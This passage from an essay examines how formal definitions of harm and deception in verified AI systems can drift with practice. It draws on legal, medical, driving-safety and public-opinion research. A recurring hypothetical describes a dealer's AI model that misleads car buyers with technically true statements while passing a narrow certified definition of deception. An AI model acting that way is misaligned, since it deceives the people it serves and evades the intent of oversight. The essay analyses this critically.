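In the golf example, Robin isn't entitled to expect clubs, so the default is the utility of not having them, and Batman does no harm. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy of many years, at the start of every season, the default is plausibly the utility of having them, and Batman harms Robin by keeping them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method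 for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a strength. On their account, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending his life may be disagreeing about the default.

In these examples the default follows past practice, so a widely used system can change it. Suppose the car buyer's utility is 1 if she hears about the April gearbox failure and 0.4 if the assistant mentions only the March inspection. If sellers normally disclose such failures, the default d is 1 and the evasive answer harms her. If most dealers have used the assistant for ten years, buyers normally get evasive answers, and anyone who sets the default by normal practice will set d to 0.4. Her utility is then not below the default, so the same answer counts as harmless. This can happen even if every buyer still thinks that misleading people is wrong.

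The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of the paper's examples, an automated car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The automated car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only other option is to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because hitting the stationary car would have been worse. Bob argues that he could have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, a developer could clear the dealer's assistant by modeling only two options, the evasive answer and silence. If silence is no better for the buyer, the evasive answer can't count as harm.

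### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, and count only the shortfalls:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

For example, suppose half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected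 harm. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments, but for treatment 2 it is a benefit of 0.4 minus a harm of 0.1. A proof that a system does well on average is therefore weaker than a proof that it harms nobody.

Beckers and colleagues object that on this definition an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and severe reaction, the doctor has surely harmed the patient, even if by accident. Richens and colleagues answer that the default depends on the question. They would compare the drug with no treatment to determine whether it was harmful, and compare a doctor's decision to withhold treatment with standard clinical guidelines to determine whether it was wrong.

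They also argue that the rival definition counts some harmless decisions as harmful. Alice keeps her golf clubs, not knowing that Eve is about to rob Bob and would have run away if he had been holding a club. Eve harms Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. Alice's decision to keep the clubs then also meets both conditions for harm, although she only failed to help him.

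Whichever side is right, both definitions leave the choice of default to whoever applies them. If the default is "standard practice" and one system produces most of that practice, its usual behavior counts as harmless. "No advice at all" is a safer default in one respect, because the system's market share doesn't directly change it. But it is a low standard, and it may fall further if people forget how to manage without advice.

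*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) builds a statistical guarantee on a baseline of this kind. Its method applies to systems that narrow an expert's options to a shortlist and, under certain assumptions, keeps average harm below a limit that the user sets. The system can cause harm only in cases where the expert would have been right without it. If experts come to rely on the system and their unaided accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the largest possible average harm also drops from 0.8 to 0.6, so the system would look safer partly because the experts had got worse.

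### How small permitted losses add up

Suppose human financial advisers give advice that scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company's automated adviser takes 90% of the market and keeps it. The definition of harm allows each version to score at most 0.05 below current average practice, which is the average score of all the advice people were getting just before that version's release. The company proves that every version stays within this limit.

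| Version | Quality of its advice | Average practice once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers only | – | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0.605 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.578 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| 10 | 0.374 | 0.407 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Every proof is correct, and the definition never changes. The quality of the system's advice nevertheless falls towards 0.20, because 90% of each loss passes into the next baseline. The losses add up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 0.5. In general:

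total loss = permitted loss / (1 − market share).

With half the market, quality would fall by a total of 0.1 and settle at 0.6. With the whole market, it would fall by 0.05 with each version and reach zero at the fourteenth.

Drug trials carry a similar risk, which statisticians call "biocreep". Regulators may approve a new drug if it is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, effectiveness can decline over several generations of drugs even though every drug passed its trial.

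The example assumes that every version goes to the permitted limit. A company has a reason to do this if good advice is expensive and customers can't recognise it. If the company wants to beat average practice instead, the same loop helps customers, because each improvement raises the baseline for the next version. Customers can also stop the decline by leaving. They probably would if the product were restaurant recommendations, which they can judge the same evening, but bad pension advice may take thirty years to show.

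The example also assumes that human advisers, who serve a tenth of the market, stay at 0.7. The slide stops at 0.20 only because they do. If they gradually adopted average practice too, the slide would continue toward zero.

A regulator could prevent most of the loss in several ways:

- **Leave the system out of the average.** If the baseline covers only human advisers, it stays at 0.7 for as long as they keep their skill, and no version can fall below 0.65.
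- **Shrink the permitted loss as market share grows.** To keep the total loss to 0.05 at a share of 90%, each version could fall at most 0.005 below average practice.
- **Give current practice only part of the weight.** If the baseline is half current practice and half an independent standard of 0.7, quality settles at about 0.61.

Freezing the baseline at 0.7 also prevents the slide, but the baseline then goes out of date. Suppose that after twenty years of research a good adviser can deliver 0.9. A system that delivers 0.65 still counts as harmless, although its customers get much less than they could. If a long recession instead means that nobody can deliver more than 0.6, no version will pass a test that only compares its quality with the baseline. The definition of Beckers and colleagues avoids this second problem, because under it an act harms someone only if a better outcome was possible.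 In their example, a successful operation brings temporary relief from an incurable disease. The patient is still worse off than a healthy person, but the surgeon did no harm.

### Medical negligence, where the standard rises

American courts have long judged doctors partly by what other doctors do, and in this case the baseline seems to have moved upwards. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes the process through a doctor who examines a swollen lymph node:

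1. She is almost certain that it is only an infection. She orders an ultrasound anyway, because a jury might find her negligent if it turned out to be cancer.
2. Enough of her colleagues do the same that the ultrasound becomes customary.
3. Courts define reasonable care by custom, so a doctor who skips the ultrasound is now negligent.
4. Cautious doctors still want a margin of safety, so they add a biopsy, and the process starts again.

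Gibson calls this *doctrinal feedback*. It requires a legal standard that refers to real practice, and practice that consistently differs from the standard. The feedback can move the standard in either direction. Gibson imagines a speed limit that keeps adjusting to the average speed of the previous 24 hours. If drivers usually go a little faster than the limit, it gradually rises. If fines are high and police radar is unreliable, careful drivers leave a margin and the limit gradually falls.

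In medicine, most incentives favour extra care. Doctors in one study thought they were three times as likely to be sued as they really were. Insurers usually pay for additional tests, and many doctors earn more by ordering them. Gibson accepts that standards could decline in theory but thinks this unlikely in medicine, because patients and doctors would abandon a clearly harmful treatment.

The company behind the automated adviser lacks some of these incentives. Doctors do more than the law requires partly because they can't tell exactly where negligence begins. A formal definition has an exact limit, and a proof shows that the system stays within it, so the company has no legal reason to leave a margin. The precision that verification requires therefore removes one of the pressures that raise the medical standard.

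Gibson's main example is electronic fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heart rate continuously during labour. Trials since 1976 have mostly found it no better at preventing death or lasting injury than checking the heartbeat at intervals, though it reduced seizures in newborns. It also led to more caesarean sections. One study estimated that doctors would carry out 2,324 unnecessary interventions for every one that might prevent cerebral palsy. The use of monitoring still grew from about 62% of American births in 1988 to 85% in 2002. Fear of lawsuits probably contributed, but so did marketing and an early belief that monitoring saved lives, so the case doesn't show how much of the growth came from the legal loop.

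Gibson also seems to overstate how closely courts follow custom when he writes that they do so "almost without exception" in malpractice cases. Peters (2024) reports in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that about 40% of states were already using the language of reasonable care by 2000, and that courts elsewhere often let experts testify about what was acceptable without asking what was usual. Peters also thinks custom is a poor standard because it protects obsolete treatments. University doctors have told him that it was legally safer to keep using discredited methods, as everyone else did, than to abandon them. A standard based on custom can therefore keep outdated practices in place as well as drift.

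Courts have long held other industries to a different rule. In 1932, in a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, moved medicine toward this rule by defining reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers, according to epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). Custom still counts as evidence, but juries can override it. The change isn't binding, and states may adopt all, part or none of it.

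Peters, who advised the drafters, quotes the physician David Eddy's warning that measuring what doctors do and making that the standard would risk "installing an inappropriate practice". The company in the adviser example sets its standard this way with every version. Under a competence standard, a court would instead ask whether other advisers regard version 4, at 0.528, as competent. Human advisers who still deliver 0.7 would presumably say no. Over time, their opinion could also follow practice, since people tend to judge common behaviour more kindly. A competence standard therefore stops practice from setting the baseline directly, but practice can still influence it through professional opinion.

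### Automated driving and the duty of care

Automated driving is the closest real case of a verified system whose definition of harm refers to normal behaviour. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because it can't stop surrounding cars from hitting it. RSS aims instead to guarantee that the car never *causes* an accident, so it needs a formal definition of blame.

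The rules put a mathematical interpretation on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they could harm others. One rule is not to hit someone from behind. The safe following distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the absence of collisions between cars in a lane with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about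 moving systems.

The theorem doesn't determine the value of B. A car could assume that the one in front might stop instantly, but then it would have to leave so much space that normal traffic would be impossible. So B has to represent the hardest braking one can reasonably expect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, and they write that the norms behind the duty of care change over time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

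For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ at 1 second and a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 103 metres. If most cars become automated and brake gently, a regulator might lower B to 6 because harder braking has become unusual. The safe distance would drop to 84 metres, and the theorem would still hold. But a human driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared to avoid a child may then be hit from behind by a car that followed every rule. Under RSS, the rear car would not be at fault. The human driver would bear the risk of braking that was once considered reasonable, because most other cars had stopped braking that hard.

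These assumptions have also entered industry standards. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, offered RSS as a starting point for IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on what safety models for automated vehicles must assume about other road users.

### The British test of a careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a baseline that refers to human drivers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. This part of the Act was still not in force in June 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), ran until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, says the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

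The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The Department notes that average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, so "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average. It is also less prone to the kind of slide in the adviser example, because it refers to how people should drive, leaves machines out of the comparison, and permits no shortfall. In practice, though, testers can't establish exact equality, and any margin of error they accept could have the same effect as the 0.05 if they compared each new vehicle with the last one approved.

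The standard lacks a definition. The Department found no clear one in the responses to an earlier call for evidence. Respondents instead described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and the draft principles use these behaviours as the test. This resembles the new standard for doctors in one respect, in that somebody has to judge what counts as competent.

### Who sets the baseline once most drivers are machines

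For now, it is fairly easy to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. The Department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than with human drivers. Such studies need plenty of people driving in similar conditions. If only a tenth of drivers are human, they may be enthusiasts, or people who rarely drive and are out of practice, and neither group would show how a careful and competent person drives.

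Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect legal precedents to clarify the duty of care, but courts could also run short of examples, because they hear fewer cases about human drivers when fewer people drive. People who learn to drive among automated vehicles may copy them, as some drivers did in the simulator studies, so the remaining human drivers would not be a fully independent standard.

The aim of making roads safer than they would "otherwise" be has a different weakness. Read literally, it compares the roads with a world without authorised automated vehicles. Suppose human drivers alone would cause 100 deaths a year and the current automated fleet causes 20. A cheaper fleet that caused 60 would still pass, although deaths would triple. If people had also lost their driving skills and would now cause 150 deaths, a fleet that caused 140 would pass. The requirement to match careful and competent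 drivers might rule out both fleets, but only if someone still knew what such drivers could do.

British ministers can update the standard by revising the principles after consulting representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups. The first version needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The baseline is therefore not frozen, but ministers can also lower the standard without a vote.

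Driving examiners may offer a more stable reference. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment that defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British agencies have adapted their own examiners' framework to automated vehicles. An entrance test doesn't depend on how people drive on average, and examiners can keep using it when few other people drive. It would stay independent only if examiners kept testing people on the road and didn't start grading them by how closely their driving matched the machines'.

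## Why public norms may resist the definition or outrun it

American judges worried about norm feedback long before AI assistants existed. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits police searches, and since *Katz v. United States* in 1967 courts have usually decided whether it applies by asking whether people reasonably expect privacy in the situation. But court rulings may shape those expectations. If judges let the police do something without a warrant, the public may stop expecting privacy there, and a later court can cite public expectations to support the first decision. This is the lock-in argument with a legal rule in place of a fixed definition, and researchers have tested it.

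### Court rulings and expectations of privacy

The Supreme Court described an extreme case in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If the government announced on national television that its agents could enter any home without a warrant, people might no longer expect privacy at home. The Court said judges should then disregard expectations that the government had "conditioned" and ask what people are entitled to expect. Most scholars who wrote about the problem assumed that ordinary rulings also shape expectations.

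Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested that assumption on *Riley v. California*. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley* in June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Federal appeals courts had often allowed such searches without one. The ruling surprised lawyers, and two of the three big television networks led their evening news with it. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans four times about phone searches, such as reading text messages, and physical searches, such as opening a backpack.

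| Survey | Participants | Expectation of privacy in a phone (1 to 5) | Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

The rise came from the 40% of participants in the second survey who said they had heard of the ruling. They averaged 3.19, while the others did not differ significantly from people surveyed before the ruling. A year later, the effect had disappeared. Expectations about physical searches and GPS tracking never changed significantly, although lawyers thought the ruling had large implications for electronic surveillance in general.

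At the end of the three later surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who hadn't heard of the ruling, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67. This increase was four times the change the ruling had produced in the whole sample after a week. Some participants were probably just repeating what the survey had told them. The same could be true of any experiment that measures opinions minutes after trying to change them, including some chatbot experiments.

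*Riley* is a less demanding test, though, because it gave people more privacy, whereas judges feared the effect of rulings that take privacy away. Participants already thought two thirds of the phone searches needed a warrant, so the ruling moved the law towards public opinion. Kugler and Strahilevitz expect people to react in much the same way to a ruling that reduces privacy, but they had no such ruling to study.

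Jacobi and Jaeger (2025), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, looked for slower changes by repeating part of a 1993 survey in which people rated how intrusive various police methods were, from 0 to 100. In a conference presentation of the work, Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) reported that their 118 online participants ranked 15 of these methods in much the same order as people had thirty years earlier (correlation 0.77). The ratings did not correlate significantly with what the Supreme Court had said about the methods. For example, courts have long let the police examine bank records, but its intrusiveness rating rose from 72 to 86.

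The only significant decrease was in the rating for police questioning someone on a public sidewalk for ten minutes, which fell from 70 to 46. Jacobi and Jaeger think people may have got used to "stop-and-frisk" policing, or that the Court's approval of it may have influenced them. Norm feedback should have roughly this effect on the rating of a practice that people often see. But drivers see police roadblocks too, and the rating for those rose from 37 to 60. With 15 methods and two quite different groups of participants, one drop is weak evidence for or against norm feedback.

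In an experiment about new technologies, Jacobi and Jaeger told the same participants what share of the public expected privacy in the information each technology stores: 23%, 51%, 74% or 89%. Participants expected more privacy themselves when they heard that a majority did, but the size of the majority made no difference.

This suggests that publishing an audit could affect the norms it measures. As long as most people object to misleading truths, an annual survey reporting this would probably strengthen their objection and work against the dealer's definition. If the objectors became a minority, the same survey would work in the definition's favour.

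### Opinions about other people's opinions

Court rulings may have more influence on what people think *others* believe than on what they believe themselves. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times around the 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples the right to marry. After the ruling, participants thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate controlled experiment, presenting a favourable ruling as likely changed both participants' own attitudes and their perception of public support.

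Perceptions can also move against a ruling. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Clark, Paluck and colleagues found in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* that people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by about 2 percentage points after the ruling. Their own views on whether abortion should be legal, or is moral, barely changed. Members of the research group suggest in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that people respond less to the decision than to the public reaction they see. People saw celebrations after the marriage ruling and protests after a draft of the abortion ruling leaked.

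If that is right, the dealer's definition won't get the help or the resistance that a famous ruling gets, because nobody celebrates or protests when a developer writes a definition of deception that leaves out misleading truths. People have to infer the norm from what sellers and their assistants do, and from whether anyone complains.

*Dobbs* also provides some evidence on the other side. The law at issue banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Participants' average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb was above 15 weeks before the final ruling and below 15 afterwards. (Doctors usually put it at around 23 or 24 weeks.) So the law's cutoff seems to have changed a factual belief among people whose moral views did not change. Similarly, car buyers might still think deception is wrong but come to believe that only false answers are deceptive. A survey about "deception"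 would then find no change, while one that described the gearbox answer would find a large one.

Some rulings divide the public instead of shifting opinion in one direction. Five days after *Riley*, the Court let some companies with religious objections leave contraception out of their employees' health insurance. Kugler and Strahilevitz found that liberals and conservatives disagreed more about this just after the ruling than before it, and that the extra disagreement had disappeared a year later. An auditor who looked only at average opinion could miss a split like this.

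### Hearing about a rule and living with it

These studies are the best evidence that public norms don't simply follow an authority. But they concern decisions that most people heard about once or not at all, while the lock-in argument is about systems that people use every day.

Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that people who never notice a ruling might still notice, over ten or twenty years, that the police behave differently, and come to see the new behaviour as normal. They doubt that this happens much, because few people experience or witness a search. Buyers, by contrast, talk to the dealer's assistant directly, but most will never learn that an answer misled them.

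They also argue that gradual change would not be much of a problem, since the public deserves credit if its expectations reflect changing realities. That seems too generous when the institution under review created the new reality. A police force that searched people unlawfully for twenty years would also change what people realistically expect.

*Riley* does show that something brought opinion back once the news had passed. In the resting-point model described earlier, opinion settles where the pull of a fixed definition balances the pull of people's own experience. A single ruling pushes opinion only once, so how quickly the effect fades is evidence about the pull of experience. Suppose three quarters of a shift disappears within a year, which is a cautious figure because the surveys found none of it left. To hold a public that started at 0.8 down to 0.4, an assistant with a definition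 of 0 would have to pull as hard as experience does. If nothing pulled people back, an assistant that strong would close three quarters of the gap between public opinion and its definition in a year.

No experiment has found a quiet influence that strong. The covert chatbot arguments in Velez and colleagues' study would close about 10% of the gap in a year if they accumulated. An influence of that size, working against a return as fast as the one after *Riley*, would leave the public at about 0.75.

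This estimate could still be badly wrong for a system in daily use. Some people probably went back to their old expectations because they forgot the ruling. The share who said they had heard of it fell from 40% to 21% in a year. Daily users have less chance to forget an assistant. Views about privacy from the police may also be unusually stable, and nobody knows how quickly people return to their old views about misleading sales talk.

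Changes to US states' marriage laws come closer to a rule that people live with, and in that case personal attitudes did change. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that passed their own legislation. States tend to legalise when opinion is already moving, so it's hard to say how much the laws contributed. The online magazine Inverse reported that in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court did so nationally, bias had been falling but then rose. One of the researchers suspects that this backlash has since faded.

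Users of the dealer's assistant didn't vote for its definition either, so they might react the same way if they found out about it. A developer could avoid that backlash by keeping the definition quiet, but then couldn't count on its authority to persuade anyone.

### When violations stop

A proof can remove violations altogether, which a court ruling can't. The legal scholars Edward Cheng and Michael Rich have written about laws that work similarly, by making an offence difficult or impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. For example, a law could require cars that won't start when they detect alcohol on the driver's breath.

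Courts test ordinary laws partly because people break them. Connecticut once banned the use of contraceptives. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the ban was constitutional, largely because the state almost never prosecuted anyone. Later that year Estelle Griswold and a doctor opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. The police arrested them, and in 1965 the Court struck down the ban in their case. If a machine had stopped anyone from handing out contraceptives, there would have been no arrest and perhaps no decision.

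A verified system that forbids too much could escape one kind of challenge, because nobody could break its rules to show that doing so does no harm. People might still resent the system, and they could sue over the refusal itself.

The dealer's definition has the opposite fault, since it forbids too little. It eliminates outright lies, which is an improvement, but those lies also caused scandals. A newspaper that catches a dealer lying about a gearbox has a reason to investigate how he sells cars in general, and may find that he also misleads buyers with true statements. Without the lie, it may never investigate. On this account, people stop arguing about honest selling because nothing draws their attention to it, and the definition stays in place without having persuaded anybody.

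### How concepts widen when their examples become rare

There is also good reason to predict the opposite. Once lies are gone, misleading truths may be the worst form of deception left, and people may judge them more harshly.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found this kind of shift in seven studies (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers then reduced that share in steps to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing equal numbers from both ends didn't change their answers.

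The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, and when the number dropped suddenly instead of gradually. It also appeared when they asked participants to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent.

Two further studies tested judgements closer to harm. In one, 48 people looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to see more of the neutral faces as threatening. In the other, participants acted as members of a research ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed experiments. After the first 96, the researchers made clearly unethical proposals rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

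The psychologist Nick Haslam had already described a similar change over decades, which he called *concept creep*. Concepts such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice have come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. Levari and colleagues give the example of "aggression", which a 1960 dictionary defined as an unprovoked attack or invasion, but which some people now also apply to making too little eye contact. They take no position on whether such changes are good.

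The experiments offer one possible cause of concept creep, but judging dots for an hour is very different from living through decades of social change. People may also have widened these concepts because victims and campaigners gave them good reasons to.

If the same happened with deception, the public's rating of misleading truths might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 after lies disappeared. The definition would still imply a rating of 0, so measured disagreement would grow, and the slow regulator, who reopens the definition when disagreement exceeds 0.5, would have even more reason to do so. The fourth step of the lock-in argument, that disagreement shrinks, would fail because the public's norms would have outrun the definition. Neither growing nor shrinking disagreement would show whether the definition was right.

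The effect on public norms depends on what replaces the lies. If straightforward answers do, the remaining misleading truths should stand out. If misleading truths do, because dealers still want to sell cars with bad gearboxes, people will encounter more of what they used to call deceptive, and their concept of deception may narrow. Levari and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they ran the dot study in reverse. As they raised the share of dots from the blue end from 6% to 50%, participants became less willing to call a dot blue.

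### Feedback and the direction of change

People who search for rare things often make the opposite mistake to Levari and colleagues' participants, and miss them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on tasks such as screening baggage and reading medical scans, in which making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to as much as 30% or 40%. This happened mainly because people required more evidence before they called something a target.

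Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. When researchers told participants after every judgement whether it was right, they became stricter about what counted as a target when targets were rare. Without feedback, participants in simple sorting tasks widened the category, as in the dot studies. This widening looks like the less reliable effect. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, novices and experts distinguished cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Feedback made both groups more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare, but according to Caruso and colleagues, withholding it produced no significant shift in either direction.

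A certificate is a kind of feedback, since it assures users that each answer from the dealer's assistant was not deceptive. People who trust it are in a similar position to a baggage screener who hears hundreds of times in a row that there was no weapon in the bag. They may well stop noticing borderline cases. But the screener's feedback is true by a standard that everyone accepts, whereas the certificate shows only that an answer was not deceptive under the developers' definition.

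A consumer group that reads sales conversations and judges them itself is more like Levari and colleagues' participants. As its staff found fewer lies, they would probably become stricter about statements that are true but misleading. They might even report that dealers were as dishonest as ever after the lying had stopped. That would be unfair to the developers, but it would maintain pressure to change the definition.

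Debate is more likely to fade if violations leave no trace and people accept the certificate as final. The concept of deception is more likely to widen if somebody still examines individual answers, can see the borderline ones and judges them without relying on the system's verdict. Most car buyers are in the first situation. A few journalists and regulators could be in the second, if anyone pays them to keep looking after the scandals stop.

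### An AI that can only cooperate

A definition can shape public norms only while people use the systems built on it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu, models one reason they might stop.

People in the model meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. With the paper's illustrative numbers, both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other person 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. *Conditional cooperators* get extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, which raises its value to them to 6. That is more than the 5 they could get by defecting, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate too.

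Nobody can see which type the other person is. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, trusting a stranger is too risky, and without AI everyone defects.

Now each person picks an AI to act for them. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each person sees which AI the other picked before acting. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows that it will cooperate, and so cooperates as well. A selfish person also knows that it will cooperate, and defects to collect the 5. Selfish people never pick the moral AI, because it would take away their option to defect.

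Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. The paper's equations then imply that 70% of them use the moral AI, with these average payoffs (leaving out the extra satisfaction):

| Group | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone, if there were no AI | 1.00 |
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish people | 2.12 |

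At first everybody gains from the moral AI, but selfish people gain most. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher payoff becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. The moral AI then becomes less useful, because its users meet fewer people who will return their cooperation and more who will exploit them. Use falls from 28% of all people at the start to 16% when conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population, and to 4% when they make up 20%. It approaches zero as their share approaches one in six.

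By then everyone is defecting and earning 1 again. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, because their preferences would not have affected what they did or earned.

It is unclear how soon verified systems might lose their users in this way. In the model, the population changes because one type of person replaces another, not because anyone changes their mind. That could take generations if people get such preferences from their parents, and public opinion might have come to match the definition long before then. A law requiring everyone to use the moral AI would also stop the decline, because selfish people could no longer choose the alternative.

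An imperfect guarantee makes the erosion slightly worse. If the moral AI let its user defect 10% of the time, it would be more attractive, and people would keep using it until conditional cooperators fell to 15.5% instead of 16.7%. The dealer's definition has a larger loophole, which a seller can deliberately use every time to take advantage of buyers without lying. The model covers only small, random failures, but it suggests that a lax definition may keep its users longer than a strict one.

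The result changes if people can refuse to deal with each other after seeing which AI the other person has. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Everyone earns 3, so selfish people have no advantage and conditional cooperators no longer decline in number. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, and the model doesn't determine which one a society will end up in.

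Car buyers can usually walk away. If enough of them refused to deal with uncertified sellers, even dishonest dealers would need an assistant that never lies. That would keep the technology in use, but it would also create the near-universal adoption that the lock-in argument assumes. The definition adopted would still let those dealers mislead people with true statements.

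## Whether later public agreement shows that the definition was right

Suppose the empirical steps of the lock-in argument prove correct. Most dealers use the assistant for twenty years, the public's rating of misleading truths falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and researchers establish that the assistant caused the fall. The developers say that the public now agrees with their definition, so it was right. Their critics say this agreement proves nothing, because the assistant caused it.

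Both arguments are incomplete. People often learn moral lessons from their surroundings, so the critics have to explain what is wrong with learning this one. The developers have to explain why the public would not have agreed just as readily with a different definition.

### Acceptance and the power that produces it

The critics' argument resembles an older one about governments. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that a legitimate state must be able to justify its power to each person it rules. A state might try to do so by pointing out that its subjects accept its authority. Williams answers with what he calls the *critical theory principle*: acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power in need of justification produced the acceptance. The reasoning goes roughly as follows, although he leaves step 3 implicit:

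1. The power to coerce people does not by itself justify coercing them.
2. A coercive power can drill people into accepting it.
3. If acceptance of that kind counted, the power would in effect be justifying itself.
4. So acceptance of that kind does not count.

Williams considers it an easy case when people at the bottom of a racial hierarchy accept the beliefs that keep them there. Even then, the principle only rules out their acceptance as evidence that the power is justified. It leaves open whether something else could justify it. If the principle applied to the assistant, the definition of deception might still be right, but the developers would have to show this without citing public agreement.

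The principle probably doesn't apply, because the assistant coerces nobody. A court, however, could use coercion. If the buyer with the broken gearbox stops paying off her car loan, a judge who follows the certified definition might order her to pay, on the ground that nobody deceived her. Williams holds that anyone who coerces people and also tells them they would be wrong to resist owes them a justification, so the court owes her one. But it was the assistant, not the court, that changed the public's mind. The principle would apply fully only if the state had also forced dealers to use the assistant, because the state's coercive power would then have helped to produce the public's acceptance.

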